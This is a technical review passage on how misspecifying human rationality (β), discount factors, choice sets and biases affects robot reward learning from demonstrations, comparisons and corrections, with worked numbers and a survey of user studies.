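Contrary to Proposition 2, raising the assumed β does not always make the robot more confident. At β = 0 the robot ignores the answer and keeps its prior. As β grows without limit, it discards every candidate reward function under which the person's choice was not the best. Between these extremes, its confidence can fall before it rises. If a robot is 90% sure of red and the person says "blue", its entropy rises from 0.47 bits if it ignores the answer to 1 bit if it assumes a 10% error rate, then falls to 0.41 bits if it assumes 1%.

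By Proposition 3, if the person mistakenly picks an option whose true reward is L below the best, the likelihood of the true reward function is at most exp(−βL), so it falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. For the earlier routes, whose true rewards differ by 2, it falls from 12% at β = 1 to two in a billion at β = 10.

Correct answers cannot easily make up for a mistake when the assumed β is too high. Under a rival reward function that values the two routes equally, either answer has a probability of 50%, so a correct answer can at most double the odds in favour of the true reward function. At an assumed β of 10, it takes 28 correct answers to cancel one mistake, compared with three at β = 1. A person whose real β is 1 gives only about seven correct answers per mistake, so a robot that assumes β = 10 will assign more and more probability to the rival, under which the person doesn't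 care which route it takes.

### When a wrong β does no harm

Given enough answers to that question, the robot that assumes β = 10 will settle on a gap of 0.2 instead of 2, because 10 × 0.2 predicts the same error rate as 1 × 2. If the robot can choose the length of θ freely, this is harmless, because shrinking every reward tenfold still ranks all behaviours correctly. If the length is fixed at one, as on the coloured grid, the robot has to make up the missing length with other weights, for instance by giving blue and green values that the person never expressed.

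*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that a wrong β never changes how the learned reward function ranks policies if the robot knows the person's whole policy and can scale the rewards freely. This holds even if the person's β depends on what they want. A wrong β is the only kind of error about a Boltzmann person that always preserves the ranking.

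Errors about the discount factor are much more dangerous. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that even a tiny one can leave the learned reward function almost unrelated to the true one. This happens because potential shaping adds terms to the reward that cancel only at the correct discount factor. Those terms can be arbitrarily large, so the amount left over at a wrong discount factor can be too. A similar result holds for errors about where actions lead. Assuming that the person acts perfectly does not avoid the problem, since that model, according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), tolerates no misspecification at all.

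In practice, a robot gets a limited number of answers, often from several types of feedback. If it assumes the same β for demonstrations and comparisons when the true values differ, no single rescaling of θ can correct for the error in both.

### When guessing low goes wrong

Ghosal and colleagues advise choosing a β that is too low rather than too high when a good estimate isn't available. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for this. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues generated demonstrations at four values of β, from random to optimal, and trained a learner on each set assuming each of the four values in turn. They compared how much probability the learner and the demonstrator gave to the best action. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a lower β than the true one. With more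 demonstrations, the correct value mattered more, though a slight underestimate still seemed safer than an overestimate.

The advice has exceptions. When Ghosal and colleagues measured the squared error of the reward parameters instead of regret, underestimating β did make the results worse. They suggest that the learned parameters differed from the true ones by a constant that did not affect behaviour. Another possible explanation is that the robot uses the mean of its posterior as its estimate. The mean of unit vectors that point in different directions is shorter than one, so a robot that assumes a low β, and therefore keeps a broad posterior, produces a short estimate. An estimate with the right direction but a length of 0.4 has a squared error of 0.36, yet leads to zero regret.

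Guessing β too low can also lead the robot to ask for the wrong type of feedback. In the toy environment with four features, suppose the person's β is 2 but the robot assumes 1. It expects 0.218 bits from a comparison and 0.158 from a demonstration, so it asks for a comparison and gets 0.249 bits, when a demonstration would have yielded 0.596. If the person's β is 1 but the robot assumes 2, it asks for a demonstration and gets 0.158 bits instead of 0.218. These figures assume that the robot interprets the answer correctly. In this example the low guess loses about six times as much information as the high one, so the argument for guessing low applies to interpreting answers, not to choosing which type of feedback to ask for.

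### Choosing the question and reading the answer

Ghosal and colleagues ran four versions of a robot that could choose between demonstrations, comparisons and stops, to separate these two uses of β. Each version chose the query using either the correct β values or a default, and interpreted the answer using either the correct values or the default.

In the main experiment, the simulated person had a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, while the default was 1 for all three. Using the correct values was particularly important when choosing the query, because they led the robot to ask for comparisons, which this person almost always answered correctly. Interpreting those answers with β = 1 then did little damage, because 1 was an underestimate.

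In a contrasting case, reported in an appendix, the person's β was 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops, while the default was 10. Even with the default, the robot mostly asked for demonstrations, which were the most reliable feedback. But it treated them as nearly perfect, so using the correct β to interpret feedback mattered more than using it to choose what to ask for. In a third case, the default was again too high for every type, but the person was most reliable at comparisons. The robot then needed the correct values both to choose the type of feedback and to interpret it.

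### Calibrating on known rewards

One remedy is to measure β. Ghosal and colleagues gave a simulated person a known reward function and found the β that made the person's answers most probable. For example, if someone picks the better of two routes in 15 out of 20 comparisons, and the routes' rewards differ by 2 each time, the best-fitting β is ln(3)/2 = 0.55.

One experiment fitted β using four known reward functions and five answers for each. The average error in the fitted β was 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for stops. If these are absolute errors, they are negligible for a β of 10 but about half the true value for a β of 0.1. Given five more answers about an unknown reward function, the robot did about as well with the fitted β as with the true one.

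Calibration can still overestimate β, which is the more dangerous error. A person with β = 1 has an 8% chance of answering 20 comparisons without a mistake when the options in each differ in reward by 2, and the best-fitting β is then infinite. A prior over β, or an upper limit on it, would prevent the robot from concluding that the person never makes mistakes.

Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to make people pursue a reward function that isn't their own. People might also put more or less effort into a made-up goal than a real one. They suggest that a robot could instead estimate β from answers about the unknown reward function by averaging over possible values of θ. This requires fixing the scale of the rewards.

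*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) describes a planner who asks people to compare allocations that come with payments. In an extension, each person has their own rationality parameter β, which the planner must also estimate. Raising a payment by a known amount changes the reward gap by that amount, so the effect on the person's answers reveals their β. The paper also interprets using one β for everyone as assuming that less rational people think for longer until they are as reliable as the rest, but it acknowledges that this may be difficult for them.

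Other recent studies vary β but don't estimate it from the person's behaviour. Baur and colleagues gave their simulated people separate values of β for comparisons and demonstrations. Bajgar, Tisnikar and their co-authors left estimating β and the reward function together to future work.

Horter and colleagues set β separately for each comparison. A language model estimates how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced the person's choice, and β falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as this probability rises. They tested the method on questions designed to trigger biases, using simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained with the varying β gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time. The rate was 42.4% before training and about 1.7% after training with a fixed β.

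A fixed β was bound to fail here because most of the labels were wrong. Any positive β then leads the learner towards the wrong answer, and its size affects only how strongly. The judge estimated which labels to distrust, so the gains depended on its accuracy. For the 21 biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, performance improved by more than 80 percentage points over a fixed β. For the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most one point.

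### Mistakes that are not random

People also make systematic mistakes, which the Boltzmann model does not allow for. Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrations with three such biases: short-sightedness, attention to extremes (caring more about the highest reward along the route than about the total), and optimism or pessimism about chance events. They added Boltzmann noise with β = 1 to each.

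Fitting β lowered regret for the first two biases but not for the third. Regret is scaled so that 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is no better than random. For a person with both short-sightedness and attention to extremes, regret was 0.37 with the default β of 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with the true model of the person. The uncertainties were around 0.1, so fitting β clearly improved on the default, but the remaining gap between the fitted β and the true model could be noise.

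Part of the reason is that the best-fitting β for a short-sighted person was similar across reward functions, so a value learned during calibration carried over to the real task. The best-fitting β for an optimist varied much more. With extreme optimism or pessimism, no combination of β and reward function fitted the behaviour well. Extremely short-sighted behaviour fitted the Boltzmann model closely, but it fitted nearly every candidate reward function equally well, so the robot couldn't tell which one was correct.

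The robot can sometimes avoid a bias by changing the type of feedback. A person's optimism about where moves will lead distorts a demonstration, but it should not affect a comparison of two finished routes, because their outcomes are already fixed.

Chan and colleagues, who showed that correctly modelled irrationality can be informative, also tested a robot that wrongly treated people with various biases as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. Its log loss was often higher than if it had simply kept its prior. In one grid, a person who looked at most four steps ahead walked to a nearby reward because they could not see a larger one further away. The robot inferred that the nearby reward was worth nearly as much as the distant one.

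Overestimating β probably explains part of this result. A robot that assumes β = 0 keeps its prior, so one that could choose the β with the lowest average log loss would never do worse than the prior. The result is therefore a strong reason not to assume β = 10 without checking, but it does not show that every Boltzmann model is worse than keeping the prior. Chan and colleagues also found that a rough model of the bias was often enough to improve on assuming Boltzmann noise. A robot usually did better if it knew the type of bias but not its strength, or if it knew the person was short-sighted but had the wrong formula for it.

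Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how quickly errors in the model of the person turn into errors in θ. In the worst case, an arbitrarily small difference between the model and the person can produce a huge error. Their proof constructs a person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions the robot happens to observe, which is unlikely in practice. They also proved a reassuring result for models in which the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of θ:

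expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

Here c measures how sharply that logarithm curves. A better model of the person tightens the limit on the error in θ, but the limit is loose if the person's actions barely depend on θ, because c is then small. This limit is compatible with the result about discount factors because Hong and colleagues assume that the demonstrations determine θ uniquely, which rules out potential shaping.

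### Wrong options and near-duplicates

A robot can know β exactly and still misread a choice if it is wrong about which alternatives the person considered. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because they noticed its flashy packaging. The shopper never noticed a cheaper bag on the shelf with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both bags will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Lowering β would weaken this conclusion but not reverse it.

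The worst of the mix-ups described earlier, in which the robot missed some real options and wrongly included the best option, had a mean regret of 2.06 and a maximum of 24.7. When the robot wrongly included the best option but missed no real ones, the mean was only 0.23. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err towards a large choice set. They also report that robots tended to be overconfident when they assumed too few options and underconfident when they assumed too many. The opposite happens in the noise-free geometry, where every extra option adds a constraint and makes the robot more certain.

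A Boltzmann model can predict choices badly even with a correct list of options if many of them are nearly the same. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose a route around an obstacle on a map. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw the same map with two more routes on the right, similar to the one already there. The Boltzmann model predicts that the share going left should drop to 23%, because it counts each route as a separate option, but 41% went left. Their proposed model divides each route's weight by the density of similar routes. It predicted 47.5%, which was not significantly different from the observed 41%.

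The same flaw distorts what a robot learns. Suppose β = 1 and the robot initially considers two reward functions equally likely. One gives the left route a value of 1 and each of the three right routes 0, and the other gives the left route 0 and each right route 1. If people really choose a side first and then a route, a demonstration on either side should raise the robot's belief in the matching reward function to 73%. Under the Boltzmann model, a demonstration on the left raises it to 81% and one on the right to only 63%. The robot learns too much from a demonstration in a sparse region of the choice set and too little from one in a crowded region.

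This pattern is common but not guaranteed. A surprising demonstration changes the robot's belief only if it is more surprising under some reward functions than under others. The effect of near-duplicate routes depends on how much they add to the normalising sum under each candidate reward function, which depends on their rewards as well as their number.

In simulations, each model inferred the reward function better when it matched the way the simulated person chose, so the new model's advantage depends on people grouping similar routes. Bobu and colleagues also collected demonstrations from 12 people who guided a robot arm carrying a mug. The robot used a sample of the arm's possible motions as its choice set. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop and the samples contained up to 100 motions, the new model's conclusions from a single demonstration varied less between samples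 than the Boltzmann model's. With 300 or more motions, the difference disappeared. When the robot learned from all 12 people's demonstrations at once, the Boltzmann model gave more consistent results, perhaps because the few demonstrations in sparse regions dominated every time. The experiment could not test which model was more accurate because the people's true reward functions were unknown.

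## Studies with people: what they show about noise and information

Researchers can't look up a real person's reward parameters, so they can't directly count wrong answers or measure how close the robot's estimate came.

One solution is to tell participants what to want and score the robot against those instructions. In *CRED* (2026), for example, participants compared trajectories under an instruction to avoid passing over electronics or crossing asphalt roads. This assumes that people adopt the assigned goal. *CRED* reports a few outliers and suggests they may not have followed the instructions. A person pursuing a different goal can be indistinguishable in the data from one who answers noisily.

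Other studies use a substitute for the true reward, such as ratings or a trajectory that the person considers ideal. Callaghan had 11 people teach simulated robots that chose among four types of feedback by information gain, with ten queries per task. Participants demonstrated their ideal trajectory before each session, and Callaghan scored the robot by how similar its trajectory was, so any slip in the demonstration lowered the score of a robot that had learned exactly what the person wanted. Ratings were also imprecise. In the pizza task, 73% of participants at least somewhat agreed that one robot had learned, compared with 55% for another. This was a difference of two people, and both robots had learned about equally well according to the similarity scores.

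In the spacecraft task, one of Callaghan's robots got worse as it asked more questions. Human noise may be the cause, but so may the set of 2,200 precomputed trajectories that the robot used to save time. Its performance also declined with simulated people when it had to use this set.

### Seven people on a slippery grid

Ghosal and colleagues tested seven people, aged 21 to 58, on their coloured grid. Each person received five reward functions and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each, for a total of 175 answers of each type.

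The researchers deliberately made demonstrating hard. The marker moved six times a second, and if the participant pressed nothing, it kept moving in its last direction. A full run of 25 moves took just over four seconds. Comparisons had no time limit, and the screen showed both routes, the number of time steps each had spent on each colour, and the colour values, so a patient participant could calculate each route's total.

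Ghosal and colleagues report that people answered the comparisons almost optimally, but do not give an error rate or the fitted values of β. Someone with an error rate of 14% has a one-in-twenty chance of answering 20 comparisons without a mistake, so even a perfect record is compatible with anything from 0.42 bits to one bit per evenly split question. The record also depends on which pairs people were shown. Reaching the goal earned a bonus of 250, so if only one of two routes reached it, almost anyone would have chosen correctly, and the answer would provide little information about β.

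To infer each reward function, the researchers used the β they had fitted to the person's answers about the other four. They compared the resulting regret with that of a robot that assumed β = 1.

| Feedback used | p-value for fitted β against β = 1 |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | 0.34 |
| Robot chooses between the two | 0.0001 |

Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations and helped most when the robot could choose between types of feedback. It made no significant difference for comparisons. The 35 trials came from seven people, five from each, so if the tests treated the trials as independent, the p-values overstate the evidence.

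These results support the claims that noise differs between types of feedback and that a robot does better when it accounts for the difference. They do not show that demonstrations are generally noisier than comparisons. Without the clock and the sliding, people might have demonstrated almost as reliably as they compared. Everyone also gave all 25 demonstrations before the first comparison, so practice may have helped with the comparisons.

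The study also cannot test the crossover, which concerns demonstrations and comparisons with the same β, because the interface made their noise levels unequal. Comparisons could have been more useful only because people answered them more accurately, even if demonstrations would have revealed more at any shared β. A test of the crossover would have to make both types harder or easier together, and would probably need more than seven people.

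### Two studies with a Fetch robot

Bıyık and colleagues asked 15 people to teach a Fetch robot's seven-jointed arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. Each person taught it in two ways. One used five demonstrations, given by steering the arm from a keyboard, and the other used one demonstration and 15 comparisons.

The researchers picked these numbers because a simulated person achieved similar accuracy with both. In simulation, 15 comparisons therefore replaced four demonstrations, or about four comparisons per demonstration. That is well below the 10 to 25 comparisons that a first demonstration replaced in their other simulations. We would expect this difference if later demonstrations mostly repeat what the first one shows.

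Participants judged that the robot trained on both demonstrations and comparisons did the task better than the one trained only on demonstrations (p < 0.05), which often made no attempt to reach the goal. Many participants had struggled to steer the arm, so each of their demonstrations was probably worth fewer comparisons than a simulated one. This evidence is indirect, though, because it relies on people's judgement of the final behaviour.

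Noise may not be the whole explanation either. Bıyık and colleagues found that the demonstration-only robot had often put too much weight on avoiding the block, which was closer to the robot in one test scene than in training. If this robot used the belief update as printed in their paper, the missing normalising sum could have contributed to the error by making people seem to want the arm far from both the block and the goal.

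Bıyık and colleagues expected demonstrations to be noisier than comparisons. Their default β was 0.02 for demonstrations, while their formula for comparisons implied a β of 1. They raised the demonstration value to 0.2 for a simulated demonstration without control errors. They chose these values by hand rather than estimating them from people's behaviour.

Their second study compared questions chosen by information gain with those chosen by volume removal. Fifteen people did simulated driving and tossing tasks, and 12 people worked with the Fetch arm. In each task, participants answered 15 questions of each kind in random order, without knowing which method had chosen each question.

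People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In driving and tossing, they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they could not tell apart. These results support the idea that subtracting the person's own uncertainty leads to better questions, which the simulations alone could not establish.

After the driving and tossing tasks, participants saw one trajectory planned from each learned reward function. They preferred the trajectory from the reward function learned with information-gain questions (p < 0.05). Since both methods had asked the same people the same number of comparisons, this is fairly good evidence that the robot learns more per answer when questions are chosen by information gain, though it does not show how much more. Because the participants' true reward parameters were unknown, nobody could count their wrong answers. Participants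 had ranked the features by importance beforehand, to encourage consistency, so their answers may have been less noisy than usual.

### Six interactions with a robot arm

Mehta and Losey assigned tasks to 15 people, which let them measure regret directly. One group of five taught a robot arm to carry a cup close to the table, another taught it to keep its distance from the person, and the third taught it to scoop and pour. Each person taught their task to four learning methods, starting afresh with each and using six interactions per method.

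| Learning method | Feedback from each person |
|---|---|
| Mehta and Losey's method | 2 demonstrations, 2 corrections, 2 comparisons |
| Behaviour cloning, which copies the person's actions | 6 demonstrations |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | 6 demonstrations |
| A method developed for Atari games | 2 demonstrations, 4 comparisons |

The method with all three types had the lowest average regret on every task. On the distance task, it significantly beat all three rivals. On the other two tasks, it beat the last two methods in the table, but its lead over behaviour cloning was not significant.

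This is weak evidence about the feedback itself, because the learning algorithm changed along with the feedback. Mehta and Losey separated the two only in simulation, where they gave their own algorithm six interactions in every possible mix of types. All three types together led to lower regret than any one or two. Corrections alone did better than demonstrations or comparisons alone. Mehta and Losey attribute the advantage of corrections over demonstrations to timing. The robot retrained after each correction, so the next one could address whatever was still wrong, whereas the simulated person gave all the demonstrations before the robot had learned anything.

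Real participants could also have corrected the robot when using the two methods that relied on demonstrations. But they chose to demonstrate the whole task every time, because the robot's behaviour was still far from what they wanted after two demonstrations.

### What a fitted β measures

A value of β fitted to real answers depends on the robot's model as well as on the person. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) taught people the dollar rewards in a delivery game, then had each person compare 40 to 50 pairs of driving fragments. Summed reward did not match their answers closely. A model based on how far each fragment fell short of the best possible driving matched them better.

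Suppose two fragments both cost the company three dollars, but one ends next to the delivery point. A model based on summed reward predicts that a person is equally likely to pick either, while a sensible person will nearly always pick the one that ends closer. If the robot fits β using summed rewards, it will mistake this consistent judgement for noise. The problem doesn't arise for complete routes with the same start, because both models rank them in the same order.

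*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) used the same kind of game and fitted the scale of the rewards to people's comparisons, which is equivalent to fitting β. With ten people per group and 50 comparisons each, those trained to judge by summed reward gave answers that fitted the summed-reward model better than an untrained group's did. Training people to judge by the shortfall from the best driving likewise improved the fit of the shortfall model (p < 0.01 for both). But the robot drove comparatively poorly when it learned from the answers of people trained on summed reward, despite the better fit.

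*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) is the closest precedent for measuring β across types of feedback on a robot. It estimates β separately for demonstrations and pushes. For a demonstration, the robot applies Bayes' rule to many combinations of θ and β. When a person demonstrated carrying a cup close to the table, the robot inferred the right θ, but a lower β than it did from a perfect computer-generated demonstration. Another computer-generated demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, and distance from the body was not one of the robot's features. The lowest available values of β were then the most probable, although this demonstration was also perfect.

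For a push, the paper uses a different formula:

estimated β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)]

Here u is the list of turning forces that the person applied to the k joints, u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the path's features in the same way, and λ is the weight on the person's effort. Doubling the wasted effort halves the estimate of β. The reward parameters do not appear in the formula, so a person who efficiently pushes the arm in the wrong direction gets a high β. This β is therefore not comparable with the β for demonstrations, and neither measures human error alone.

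### The missing measurement

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fitted β to more than one type of feedback from the same people on the same task. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) measures how much of the true reward a robot recovers on a real arm, but participants gave only demonstrations. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants typed corrections, but experts supplied the demonstrations. Ghosal and colleagues collected data suitable for such a fit from their seven participants, though they used an interface designed to make one type of feedback hard to give.

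The finding that people answer comparisons almost perfectly does not settle whether a comparison or a demonstration reveals more. In the toy environment with four features, a demonstration reveals more than the best comparison once β exceeds 1.57, if both share the same β. If people never made mistakes in comparisons, that threshold would rise only slightly, to about 1.8, because even then the best comparison would yield only 0.5 bits. Measuring the β of people's demonstrations would therefore be more useful than measuring the β of their comparisons, provided the task's interface does not determine the result in advance.
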